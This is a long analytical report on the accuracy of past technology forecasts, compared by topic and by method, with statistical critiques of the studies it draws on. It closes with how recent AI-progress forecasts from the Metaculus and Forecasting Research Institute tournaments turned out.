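One reason to group AI with robotics is that many old forecasts described intelligent machines as robots. Another is that a robot working without human control has to perceive its surroundings and decide what to do. Fye and colleagues put autonomous and robotic technologies in one category. This works for a driverless truck but not for a translation or diagnosis program, which has no body. It also combines AI with industrial robots that repeat fixed movements and need little intelligence.

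Some organizations give AI a class of its own. The US Army War College team lists it separately from autonomous technology, robotics and information technology. The Institute for the Future's *20 Combinatorial Forecasts* has separate headings for AI, distributed computation and information networks. A separate class lets researchers compare predictions about machine intelligence without mixing in predictions about processors or factory equipment.

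A separate class for AI forecasts would probably be small in a collection of old forecasts, so its success rate would be very uncertain. Its boundary also shifts, because people often stop calling a program AI once it becomes routine. If analysts leave out programs that now seem ordinary, they remove successes and keep the predictions that haven't come true, which makes AI forecasts look less accurate than they were.

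For a study of AI forecasts, a separate class is still the best choice if researchers define it by the predicted task. They could include any forecast that a machine would do something that required human judgment, language or perception when the forecast was made. Translation, diagnosis and driving would all qualify, whatever people call those systems today. Researchers could also repeat the analysis with the AI forecasts classed under computers and then under robotics. This would show how much the result depends on the class, which matters when people use one class's record to judge current AI timelines.

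Other classes change over time too. A smartphone is a computer, a telephone and a camera, so old forecasts of a pocket telephone and a pocket computer may describe the same product. The Army War College team expected more such combinations. It identified 31 likely innovations across its eight disciplines and at least six substantial ways in which they would converge within 15 years.

Researchers who check old forecasts can sort them by the categories that made sense when the forecasts were written or by those that make sense now. The older categories better reflect what the forecaster was trying to predict, while the current ones are easier to apply to new forecasts. Mullins's team had a similar problem with geography, because some forecasts were about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which no longer existed. The team kept a summary of each forecast's wording next to its domain label, so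 other researchers can re-sort the forecasts as technologies and categories change.

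## Which topics were forecast more accurately

Four groups of researchers have compared forecasts about different technologies. Although they defined their categories differently, each found that forecasts about computers, communication or information technology were the most accurate or close to it. The 2018 study compared broader subjects, and its clearest result is that forecasts about the economy did badly. The size and cause of the advantage for computing are much less certain.

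### Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations

Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* reports the largest gap in accuracy between fields. A panel of eight judged about 80% of the 1967 forecasts in computers and communication correct, but half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. The panel judged about 45% of all 100 forecasts correct.

The highest-rated forecasts show the same pattern. Three of the top four concerned computers or communication, and the other concerned lasers. The bottom four included human hibernation, cheap and reasonably effective defense against ballistic missiles, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

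The strength of this evidence depends on the number of forecasts in each field, which Albright's published summary doesn't give. Suppose computers and communication had 11 forecasts, the average for the nine fields, and nine of them succeeded. If the 45 successes had fallen at random among the 100 forecasts, that field would have received at least nine of them about 1% of the time. But any of the nine fields could have stood out by luck, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to about 0.6%, and the result would not meet it. If the field had 20 forecasts and 16 successes, the probability of doing at least that well by chance would be only 0.05%, and chance would be a poor explanation.

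Hines, who coordinates the University of Houston's graduate program in foresight, graded the 100 forecasts himself because the panel's result seemed low. He and his colleagues had put the accuracy of their own forecasts at about 67%. Grading strictly, he found that 49% of the innovations Kahn and Wiener forecast had clearly occurred by the turn of the century, which was similar to the panel's figure. He judged another 25% to be close to correct, so a more generous grader could have reported 74%.

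Muehlhauser accepted the panel's ratings and used them to assess Kahn and Wiener's judgment. Kahn and Wiener had written that responsible opinion could be found to support the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. If they meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would arrive by 2000, they were right about half as often as they expected. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of their answers to general knowledge questions tend to be right 70 to 80% of the time.

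The sentence could also mean that Kahn and Wiener gave 90 to 95 of the innovations a high chance, perhaps 65 to 90% each. Even with 90 innovations at 65% each, they should have expected 58 or 59 successes. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, described as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Those odds correspond to probabilities from 17% to 83%, so he infers that Kahn and Wiener gave each of the 100 more than 83%. This assumes that the probabilities in the two lists don't overlap, but the second list could have been less likely only on average. Kahn and Wiener look overconfident under either reading. If they were equally confident in every field, their confidence was about right for computers and communication and far too high for most other fields.

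### Computers and robots in the defense studies

In the 2011 study, Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. They could not explain the difference from their data, and technology area was not one of the two attributes that had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The study had only about 300 forecasts divided among many areas, so the difference could be due to chance.

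The 2012 study had more than three times as many forecasts, so it could better test whether forecasts about computers and robots are more accurate. Mullins summarizes the earlier studies' findings on method and forecast length but mentions no difference between technology areas. Unless the full 2012 report confirms it, the advantage for computers and robots is an unexplained pattern in one sample.

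### Domains in the 2018 study

The next table gives success rates for the six domains. The intervals and p-values were recalculated from Mullins's counts. Each p-value is from a one-sided Fisher's test of whether forecasts in that domain succeeded more often than forecasts about the economy.

| Domain | Successes | Success rate | Approximate 95% interval | p-value against economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
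| Demographics | 56 of 135 | 41% | 34–50% | 0.0002 |
| Natural resources | 10 of 25 | 40% | 23–59% | 0.03 |
| Technology | 47 of 128 | 37% | 29–45% | 0.003 |
| Energy | 10 of 32 | 31% | 18–49% | 0.11 |
| Environment | 7 of 24 | 29% | 15–49% | 0.20 |
| Economy | 17 of 91 | 19% | 12–28% | – |

Mullins concluded that economic forecasts were statistically the least accurate of all. The counts support this for comparisons with forecasts about demographics, technology and, less firmly, natural resources. Only the differences from demographics and technology are significant at the 0.01 threshold set by a Bonferroni correction for five comparisons. The counts don't show that economic forecasts were less accurate than those about energy or the environment, but those two groups may be too small to reveal a difference.

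Mullins cited p-values of 0.94 to 0.99 to support the conclusion that forecasts about the economy were less accurate than those in the other domains. But these came from tests of whether economic forecasts were *more* accurate, so the high values show only that they weren't. For the comparison with energy, the p-value of 0.94 corresponds to about 0.11 in a test of whether economic forecasts were less accurate.

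The domain counts also contain an error. They add up to 147 successes, five fewer than the 152 in Mullins's tables by method and by forecast length. If all five missing successes were environmental, the environment's rate would rise from 29% to 50%, the highest of the six domains. The economy's rate would still be the lowest, at 24%, even if all five were economic. The environment count may be too low, because the published p-value for the test comparing demographics with the environment is 0.59, while the listed 7 successes in 24 environmental forecasts would give 0.18.

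The order of the other five domains therefore means little. Even the gap between the two largest, demographics and technology, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

The 74 failed predictions about the economy may also stem from fewer than 74 independent mistakes. For example, *Facing the Future* predicted several countries' shares of world output. The shares must add up to 100%, so overestimating one country's share means underestimating others.

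### Military technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts that five authors or groups made in the 1990s about land warfare in 2020. The sources include a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by Ralph Peters, then a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists independently judged the forecasts, each covering only the subjects they knew. Kott and Perconti then settled disagreements, giving more weight to the judges who knew the subject best.

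A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, developers in any technologically developed country had built a system and qualified it through tests, offered one for sale, or put one into use, even experimentally. Judges could give partial credit between 0 and 1, but 71 of the 81 forecasts scored exactly 0 or 1. The average score was 0.76.

| Category | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
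| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons against visible targets | 0.50 |

Kott and Perconti combined the first three categories into an informational group of 38 forecasts, which averaged 0.87, and the other four into a physical group of 43 forecasts, which averaged 0.65. If scores of at least 0.5 count as successes, 36 of the 38 informational forecasts succeeded (95%), compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones (70%), a difference with a p-value of 0.004. If only scores above 0.5 count, the successes fall to 32 and 27, and the p-value rises to 0.035.

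They appear to have drawn this division after seeing the seven averages, which makes the p-values overstate the evidence. Albright had already reported a similar pattern in other forecasts, which supports the division. The boundary is also blurred, because several forecasts in the category on hitting targets out of sight, which scored highest in the physical group, concern munitions that find a target on their own and so depend on sensors and computing.

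Some of the forecasts contradict each other. One source predicted that lasers on combat aircraft could destroy other aircraft, while another predicted that laser weapons would not be available on air or ground platforms. Two forecasts about electromagnetic guns conflict in a similar way. All four are among the nine forecasts about weapons against visible targets, so that category could not have scored above 0.78. If each pair earned one point in total, removing both pairs would raise the physical group's average only from 0.65 to 0.67, so the contradictions don't explain the gap.

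### Japan's expert surveys

Japan has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes how twelve expert panels checked the predictions from the first five surveys, each of which had 644 to 1,149 topics. The panels classified each topic as fully, partially or not realized at the time of checking. They didn't compare the predicted and actual years, because the exact date of realization was often hard to determine.

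About 70% of the topics were at least partially realized. Fields close to everyday life, such as health care, life science, security and the environment, did well on this measure. Information and communication technology did well when only full realization counted. Transport and energy did badly.

Partial credit makes a large difference. IFENG's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results 20 years after each survey:

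| Survey | Fully realized | Partially realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The success rate for the fifth survey is 68% or 10%, depending on whether partially realized predictions count. IFENG notes that predictions of widespread use are hard to judge because adoption depends on social conditions, and that panels often called them partially realized. A field with many such predictions will look more accurate when partial realization counts. This may be why health and the environment did well on one measure and information technology on the other.

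The reasons for failure also differed by field. In medicine and health care, panels cited technical problems for more than 75% of the unrealized topics. For example, experts expected an HIV vaccine by 2003, and the predicted date for preventing the spread of cancer moved later with each new survey. Cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport, construction and space. In communication, a rival technology had more often made the predicted one unnecessary, so forecasters could be right about what people would be able to do but wrong about the equipment. Respondents to the fifth survey predicted that an international network using the ISDN telephone standard would cover almost every country by 2004. The panels counted this as unrealized because an alternative had arrived.

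### Whether steady trends explain the difference

Albright attributes the computing result to the steady trend in capability and cost. He adds that such a trend helps sustain itself, because cheaper technology lets more people experiment with it and improve it.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how well cost trends last by forecasting past costs of 53 technologies from earlier data and comparing the forecasts with the actual costs. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

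Price trends vary widely. Over 150 years, the price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three after inflation, with no long-term direction. Nuclear electricity became two to three times more expensive. The price of solar modules fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars.

Farmer and Lafond's basic model treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

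*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, *μ* is its average yearly change, and *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Each year's cost starts from the previous year's, so shocks accumulate. A forecast extends the latest cost at the average past rate of change.

Solar modules show how this works. Their price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, so the forecast for 2030, 17 years after the last data point, is:

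$0.82 × 0.9¹⁷ ≈ $0.14 per watt

Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that the 2030 price would be at least as high as the 2013 price, which is six times their central forecast. In their model, a price of one-sixth the central forecast or less is about equally likely, so there is also about a 5% chance of 2 cents or less. The 90% range therefore runs from about 2 to 82 cents, which shows that a price 17 years ahead is uncertain even for a technology known for its steady trend.

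Scoring forecasts by date, as the 2018 study does, favors quantities that change quickly, and the model shows by how much. Suppose a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead. In this model, the variance of the error in the logarithm of the cost is:

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With *K* at 0.1, 20 years of data and a 20-year forecast, the typical cost error is a factor of about 1.9. Dividing the error in the logarithm of cost by its yearly rate of change gives a rough error in years. The next table shows this error for three hypothetical technologies that differ only in how fast their costs fall. In the 2018 study, the window for a 20-year forecast is six years on either side.

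| Yearly fall in cost | Typical error in the date | Chance of falling within the window |
|---|---|---|
| 29% (halving every two years) | 1.8 years | More than 99% |
| 10% | 6 years | 68% |
| 3% | 21 years | 23% |

The three forecasts are equally uncertain about cost, but their success rates would be very different. Computer hardware has improved roughly as fast as the first technology, so hardware forecasts will tend to do better in studies that score dates. The same effect may lower the success rate of demographic forecasts. If a population grows by 2% a year, a forecast that gets its size wrong by 15% gets the date wrong by about seven years and counts as a failure. Real technologies also differ in *K*, which the table holds constant.

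However, a steady trend in one technology may not hold across its whole field. Energy, for example, includes solar modules, coal and nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. A low success rate for energy forecasts as a whole is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of a solar price forecast.

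Forecasters also can't tell from a component's trend when someone will build a particular application. *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (Bell and Gray, 1997) based its outlook for computing on established trends, including an industry roadmap under which a chip would hold 450 times as many transistors in 2010 as in 1997. But Bell, a computer engineer, admitted that his earlier forecasts about software had been too optimistic. In Japan's fifth survey, experts expected new verification techniques to eliminate errors in large software by 2009, but the panels judged that technical difficulties had prevented this. The translating machines RAND forecast arrived 25 years late, despite decades of rapid progress in hardware.

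In *futurist predictions*, Luu found that people who applied a few big ideas to every question generally did poorly, whether or not the ideas were correct. Some relied too heavily on trends, such as those who believed Moore's law was supremely important.

### Easier questions, lenient judging and the choice of items

Computing forecasts may have been more accurate because they were easier to make. Schnaars and Carvalho (2004), in *Predicting the market evolution of computers*, studied what people expected of computers from the mid-1940s until 1964, when computers were a clear market success. They concluded that it was only before 1950 that experts failed to foresee how computers would change people's lives. When Kahn and Wiener predicted pervasive business use of computers in 1967, businesses were already buying them, whereas human hibernation was not yet in use.

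Muehlhauser notes that nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely they thought the same 100 innovations were. An 80% success rate for the computing forecasts would show no special foresight if most of those experts would have given them a 90% chance, but it would be impressive if they would have said 30%. The effects of easy questions and steady trends are also hard to separate, because a visible trend is one thing that makes a question easy.

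Lenient judging can greatly raise overall success rates. Kott and Perconti's average of 0.76 is far above the 14% that they say Fye and colleagues found for forecasts of 11 years or more. One reason is that Kott and Perconti accept anything that exists by the target year, while the defense studies count an event that comes much too early as a failure. RAND's forecast of lightweight rocket weapons would have passed Kott and Perconti's test because the bazooka existed long before 1984. Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the forecasts they assessed pointed to directions in which research had made significant progress and was still active. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) summarizes the accuracy as "76% or better", depending on the definition.

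Lenient judging can explain a difference in accuracy between topics only if it helps some topics more than others. Topics with broadly worded forecasts could benefit more. Kahn and Wiener predicted cheap, high-capacity communication "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes", and almost any successful network would have fulfilled that forecast. A forecast of months-long human hibernation is much harder to judge leniently. The Japanese results also suggest that a different judging rule can change which fields do best. A fairer comparison would apply the same test to every topic, such as whether a working prototype existed by the predicted year.

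Forecasters and researchers also choose which items enter a comparison. Kahn and Wiener listed only innovations they considered very likely, so their 80% for computers and communication covers only the forecasts they were most confident in. Kott and Perconti left out naval and air operations, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and technologies too sensitive to judge from public sources. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so a statement that something was possible if research went well became a prediction that it would happen. This may have lowered the measured accuracy of forecasts about speculative weapons more than those about sensors or communications, since cautious forecasters have more reason to add caveats to speculative ideas.

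These comparisons all leave out important technologies that forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti consider this omission a more serious limitation than the difficulty of judging forecasts.

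## Whether method and topic effects can be separated

The success rates by method and by topic come from the same forecasts, so an apparent effect of topic may really be an effect of method, or vice versa. Statisticians call this *confounding*. For example, if a hospital sends its sickest patients to its best surgeon, that surgeon may have the highest death rate because the cases are harder. In the 2018 study, each organization chose its own topic, method, time frame and how ambitious to make its predictions.

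### When a method is a single document

Nearly all the qualitative trend analysis forecasts come from NASA's 1976 report, and nearly all the expert sourcing forecasts come from RAND's 1964 study, so comparing the methods means comparing these two documents. NASA's experts wrote about space technology, while RAND's panel made its forecasts earlier, often looked further ahead, and covered topics from vaccines to weapons. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap between their success rates of 41% and 16%.

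Quantitative trend analysis has three main documents, which show how much results can vary under one label.

| Document | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, *Outlook for Space*, volume on management of information | 19 of 28 | 68% |
| United Nations, *Growth of the World's Urban and Rural Population* | 17 of 40 | 43% |
| UN Food and Agriculture Organization, *Agriculture: Toward 2000* | 2 of 10 | 20% |

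The three documents' highest and lowest success rates are 48 percentage points apart. If the documents had the same underlying success rate, they would differ this much only about 2% of the time. Among the five larger methods, the largest gap is only 31 points, between quantitative trends and expert sourcing.

Quantitative trend analysis ranks first only because of the NASA volume. Without that volume's forecasts, the method's success rate is 37% (19 of 52), slightly lower than that of models.

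The volume's label as quantitative trend analysis is also open to question. According to Mullins's source list, each forecast in it came from one person actively involved in research on that technology. They may well have extended measured trends, but they were also experts giving their own judgment. If the 28 forecasts were counted as expert sourcing instead, that method's success rate would rise to 33%, only four percentage points below that of the remaining quantitative trend forecasts.

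The volume's topic and the way analysts judged its forecasts may also have raised its measured accuracy. It covers information management, and forecasts about computing and information technology did well in other collections. The analysts needed "moderate" interpretation for 79% of its verdicts, the highest share for any document, which gave them more room for generous readings.

Only one document, the IPCC's first assessment, contains several forecasts labeled with each of two methods. Subtracting the other documents' counts from Mullins's totals leaves three successes among its seven scenario forecasts and one among its eight source analysis forecasts. This comparison is fairer than most because the authors, year and general subject are the same. But if the two methods were equally accurate, chance would still favor scenarios at least this strongly 23% of the time.

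### Forecasts that fail together

Forecasts from one document share assumptions, so a single mistake can make many of them inaccurate. If UN demographers misjudge how quickly people will move to cities, they may get the urban population of a dozen countries wrong.

Some forecasts are almost duplicates. NASA's 1976 report predicted that imaging devices on Earth-observing satellites would be able to return between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ bits a day in 2000. It also predicted that at least one such satellite would return 10¹³ bits a day. The Terra satellite, launched in 1999, sent back about a sixth of that amount. Both forecasts failed, so the study counts two failures for what was essentially one mistake.

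Fisher's test treats every forecast as independent evidence. Mullins acknowledges in the appendix that the data are not independent and identically distributed, and gives this as a reason for not using standard tests on the timing errors. The same problem affects the tests of success rates, but Mullins does not account for it there.

A formula from survey statistics shows how much this can matter. If *n* forecasts come in groups of *m*, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, they contain about as much information as this many independent forecasts:

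*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of only 0.1, RAND's 58 forecasts in the statistical tests carry about as much information as nine independent ones, and the 78 from quantitative trend analysis about as much as 19. The p-value for the difference between the two methods then rises from 0.0001 to between 0.03 and 0.05, depending on the approximation.

The three quantitative trend documents suggest a correlation of about 0.13, but three documents are too few for a reliable estimate. Success rates among the documents labeled "models" vary no more than chance would produce, and the same is true of the main scenario documents. The published p-values are probably too small, by an unknown amount.

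Comparing whole documents avoids having to guess the correlation. Twelve documents supplied at least ten verified forecasts each, and RAND's had the lowest success rate. If the order were random, any particular document would come last one time in twelve, or 8%. The three quantitative trend documents ranked first, second and eleventh. Three documents picked at random would have a rank sum at least that low about 19% of the time. Neither result is statistically significant, but with only twelve documents, this approach could easily miss a real difference between methods.

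### Whether method explains the economy's poor result

Mullins suggested that economic forecasts may have done badly partly because so many used scenarios, one of the less accurate methods. *Standardization* offers a rough check by estimating how many economic forecasts would have succeeded if each method had been as successful for them as it was overall.

| Method | Economic forecasts | Method's overall success rate | Expected successes |
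|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 48 (53%) | 30% | 14.4 |
| Models | 34 (37%) | 38% | 12.8 |
| Quantitative trends | 9 (10%) | 48% | 4.3 |
| Total | 91 | – | 31.5 (35%) |

Only 17 of the 91 forecasts about the economy succeeded, or 19%. The success rate expected from their mix of methods is 35%, the same as the rate for all 435 verified forecasts, so the mix of methods explains almost none of the poor result for economy forecasts.

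One flaw in this calculation is that the overall rates include the economic forecasts, which pull them down. The same three methods succeeded in 102 of 231 non-economic forecasts, or 44%. Mullins doesn't report how the 17 economic successes were divided among the methods, but every possible division gives an expected rate between 40% and 45% when the calculation uses only non-economic forecasts. Correcting the flaw therefore makes the economy's result look worse.

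The calculation also assumes that a method works equally well on every subject, and it ignores differences between documents that use the same method. If each economic forecast instead had the success rate of its document, the expected rate could be as low as about 27% and still fit the published counts. Differences between documents could therefore account for up to half of the gap between 35% and 19%.

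However, the economic forecasts may have lowered the documents' success rates. Only 25% of the forecasts in *Facing the Future* succeeded, which could be because the document was poor or because its subject was hard to forecast. Someone with the full dataset could investigate this by comparing economic forecasts with other forecasts from the same document.

Topic may also explain some of the differences between methods. More than a third of the scenario forecasts were about the economy, but none of the expert-sourcing forecasts were. The next table shows each method's estimated success rate on other topics, assuming that economic forecasts succeeded 19% of the time whatever the method.

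| Method | Share about the economy | Success rate, all forecasts | Estimated rate outside the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 11% | 48% | 51% |
| Models | 31% | 38% | 46% |
| Qualitative trends | 0% | 41% | 41% |
| Scenarios | 36% | 30% | 37% |
| Expert sourcing | 0% | 16% | 16% |

The gap between quantitative trends and models falls from ten points to five, so half of it may come from forecasts about the economy. Expert sourcing falls further behind, because RAND's panel did badly even though it didn't cover the least accurate topic. The panel may still have chosen harder questions within the topics it covered.

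### Why the failed regression shows little

Mullins also tried multiple regression, which estimates how each attribute relates to an outcome while holding the others fixed. The team tested combinations of up to four variables, drawn from attributes such as method, domain and time frame. It kept a model only if the p-value was at most 0.05 and the adjusted *R*² was at least 0.8. No model met both conditions, and Mullins concluded that "a predictive model of forecast accuracy could not be developed".

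*R*² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for, and adjusted *R*² includes a penalty for adding variables. Requiring a value of at least 0.8 makes sense for predicting how individual forecasts will turn out, but it is far too strict for finding out whether method or topic makes any difference to accuracy.

The most significant difference between methods in the study, between quantitative trends (49% success) and expert sourcing (17%), illustrates this. It accounts for only about 11% of the variation in success among forecasts from those two methods. Knowing that a forecast came from trend analysis lets someone predict whether it succeeded little better than a coin toss would. The team's filter would have discarded this effect and anything smaller.

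The team also chose an unsuitable outcome for the regression, the signed timing error. Because early and late errors cancel out, the regression could detect a tendency to predict too early or too late, but not a difference in accuracy. It also had to leave out events that never happened, and the methods differed most on those events.

A logistic regression, which is designed for yes-or-no outcomes, would fit the question better:

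log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = constant + method + topic + forecast length + document

Here *p* is the probability of success, and the document term allows for forecasts in the same document that succeed or fail together. The model could help separate the effects of topic and document where documents cover several topics, but it could not separate the effect of expert sourcing from that of RAND's 1964 study.

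### Comparing methods on the same technologies

Researchers can avoid much of this confounding by using different methods to forecast the same quantity. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) does this for six energy technologies. It compares *expert elicitations*, in which specialists estimate future costs and the uncertainty in those estimates, with forecasts from four statistical models.

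The models used either Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total deployment doubles, or Moore's law, under which it falls by a fixed percentage each year. The researchers started the models' forecasts at various past dates and compared both kinds of forecast with actual costs in 2019. The forecasts extended at most ten years ahead.

The models did better than the experts overall. Their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often, and their median forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. Both approaches were too pessimistic about progress. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the climate research center CMCC, reports that median forecasts were above the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

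This is better evidence about method than the 2018 comparison between RAND's panel and the UN's population trends, because the experts and models forecast the same subject, target date and outcome. But six technologies are a small sample. If experts and models were equally good, the models would come closer on at least five of the six about 11% of the time. The technologies also belong to one sector and shared many of the same policies and market conditions, so they aren't six independent tests. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models are better in most cases.

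The researchers also ran the models after the outcomes were known, while the experts had made their forecasts beforehand. Even if a model uses only old data, researchers may choose its form knowing which kinds of model have worked. Farmer and Lafond also note that expert forecasts, unlike the cost trends they tested, are very hard to assess for accuracy.

Wider ranges are more likely to contain the right answer, which may explain part of the models' advantage. For costs in 2030, Meng and colleagues found that experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) also reports that actual values fall outside experts' ranges too often. It is harder to explain the models' closer medians by the width of their ranges, because widening a range doesn't move its middle.

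"Models" covers methods that can produce very different forecasts. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on past costs of the same 62 technologies, and Wright's law gave the best forecasts. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen from water, found that even forecasts that assume the same learning rate can differ substantially, depending, for example, on whether they assume that experience in one region lowers costs in another.

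More elaborate models aren't necessarily better. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* argues that traditional models of the energy system and economy have consistently overestimated the cost of renewable technologies. A result that favors Wright's law is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of a simulation like the one in *The Limits to Growth*, although Mullins would call both "models".

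Accuracy also depends on the period being forecast. Berkeley Lab, an American national laboratory, estimated that the learning rate for onshore wind costs averaged 35–46% over about five years in the late 2010s, two to four times the long-term rate. A model that extended the long-term trend would have missed most of this acceleration, so an expert who also missed it did not necessarily do worse than the model.

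A more recent disagreement, about the cost of geothermal power, cannot be settled yet. The International Energy Agency used expert elicitation in 2024 to project that costs could fall by up to 80% by 2035. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt, 2026) used cost data from 206 plants and estimated that costs had risen by about 20% each time the world's total capacity doubled (90% interval 3% to 41%).

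Even here, the expert forecasts and the trend don't cover quite the same thing. The historical data come from conventional plants, which need naturally hot water underground, while hopes for lower costs rest partly on newer designs that don't. The trend also depends on where researchers measure it. Costs fell by 18% per doubling in the United States but rose by 53% in New Zealand. Mueller and colleagues interviewed 51 specialists to find out why, and consider rapid worldwide cost declines unlikely even for the newer designs. They use experts to judge whether a past trend still applies, and a comparison of expert and model forecasts would not test this use of experts.

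These comparisons are only possible for technologies with a history of measured costs, which favors statistical methods because they can't produce a forecast without data. For emerging technologies, CMCC notes, experts are often the only source. RAND's panel, for example, had no series of past measurements to extrapolate from when it predicted the date of a Mars landing. Evidence that models predict the costs of established technologies more accurately than experts do therefore doesn't show which method a planner should use for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

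### What a randomized comparison would need

In the kind of experiment Muehlhauser would have preferred, researchers would write precise questions about several topics. They would then randomly assign teams of forecasters to methods and give every team the same information, deadline and amount of time. People who didn't know which method had produced each forecast would judge the outcomes.

Each method would need many teams. With only one team per method, the better method might simply have had the better team, which was the problem with RAND's study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 45%, researchers would need about 160 independent forecasts per method. If each team made 20 forecasts whose outcomes had a correlation of 0.1, they would need about 460 forecasts from 23 teams per method. Having every team answer the same questions could reduce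 this number, because differences in difficulty would cancel out, but the list of questions would have to be long enough to represent each topic.

The questions should include some unlikely events, and forecasters should answer with probabilities. Researchers should also score a simple baseline on the same questions.

Researchers can't randomize topic in the same way, because they can't turn a question about economic growth into one about satellites. They could choose questions at random from a large pool for each topic and have the same teams answer every question chosen. This would prevent differences between forecasters from distorting the comparison, but some topics might still look easier because their questions were about smaller changes. Researchers could reduce this problem by matching questions on difficulty, for example using probabilities that a separate group gave before the experiment.

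Researchers can give a formula only old data and test its predictions without waiting ten years, but they can't test human experts this way because the experts already know how things turned out.

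## How forecasts about AI that have come due turned out

Researchers have to wait for new forecasts to come due to test human experts fairly, but in AI the wait is often short. Most of the AI forecasts checked so far looked less than five years ahead, a shorter range than any forecast in the 2018 study. They came from forecasting platforms, expert panels, extrapolated trends, and scenarios.

The results don't reproduce the 2018 ranking of methods. A simple trend extrapolation made one of the larger errors. Whether forecasts predicted slower or faster progress than occurred seems to have depended more on their subject than on their method.

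### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one. The tournament offered prize money and had 111 questions, with forecast horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzed the combined forecast for each of these 69 as it stood when the question closed.

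The questions covered scores on AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), computing power, numbers of research papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. Each forecast was a probability distribution over possible values. Prieto looked for bias by checking where the true value fell in each distribution. If the forecasts were unbiased, the true value should be above the median about half the time and equally likely to fall in any tenth of the distribution.

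Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and of research papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though that could be chance. These errors cancelled out, so there was no evidence of bias across all 69 questions.

Prieto doubts that some of the tournament's questions measured AI progress. One measure of computing power was the combined capacity of the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. The number of papers published in six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the results mostly cover an earlier period of AI development.

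The forecasts were only a little better than chance. Prieto used a log score, which is higher when a forecast puts more probability near the true value. A forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. The tournament's forecasts averaged 0.70, and about 70% of them scored above zero. All resolved Metaculus questions of this kind, across all subjects, averaged 2.17.

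This comparison doesn't show that AI is harder to forecast than other subjects. If the allowed range is very wide, almost any sensible forecast scores far above zero, so the average depends partly on how people wrote the questions. Scores also vary between sets of AI questions. In an earlier Metaculus series, a group of top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on 11 questions.

Prieto found no sign that longer-range forecasts were less accurate, but mainly compared forecasts of less than one year with those of about two years.

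### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks to humanity. The participants included specialists and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had resolved. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were equally accurate overall and both did much better than educated members of the public.

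Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated improvements in climate technology. Because the same people answered both kinds of question, general pessimism about technology can't explain their errors on AI.

The AI questions included scores on three benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the scores AI models reached.

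| Benchmark | What it tests | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

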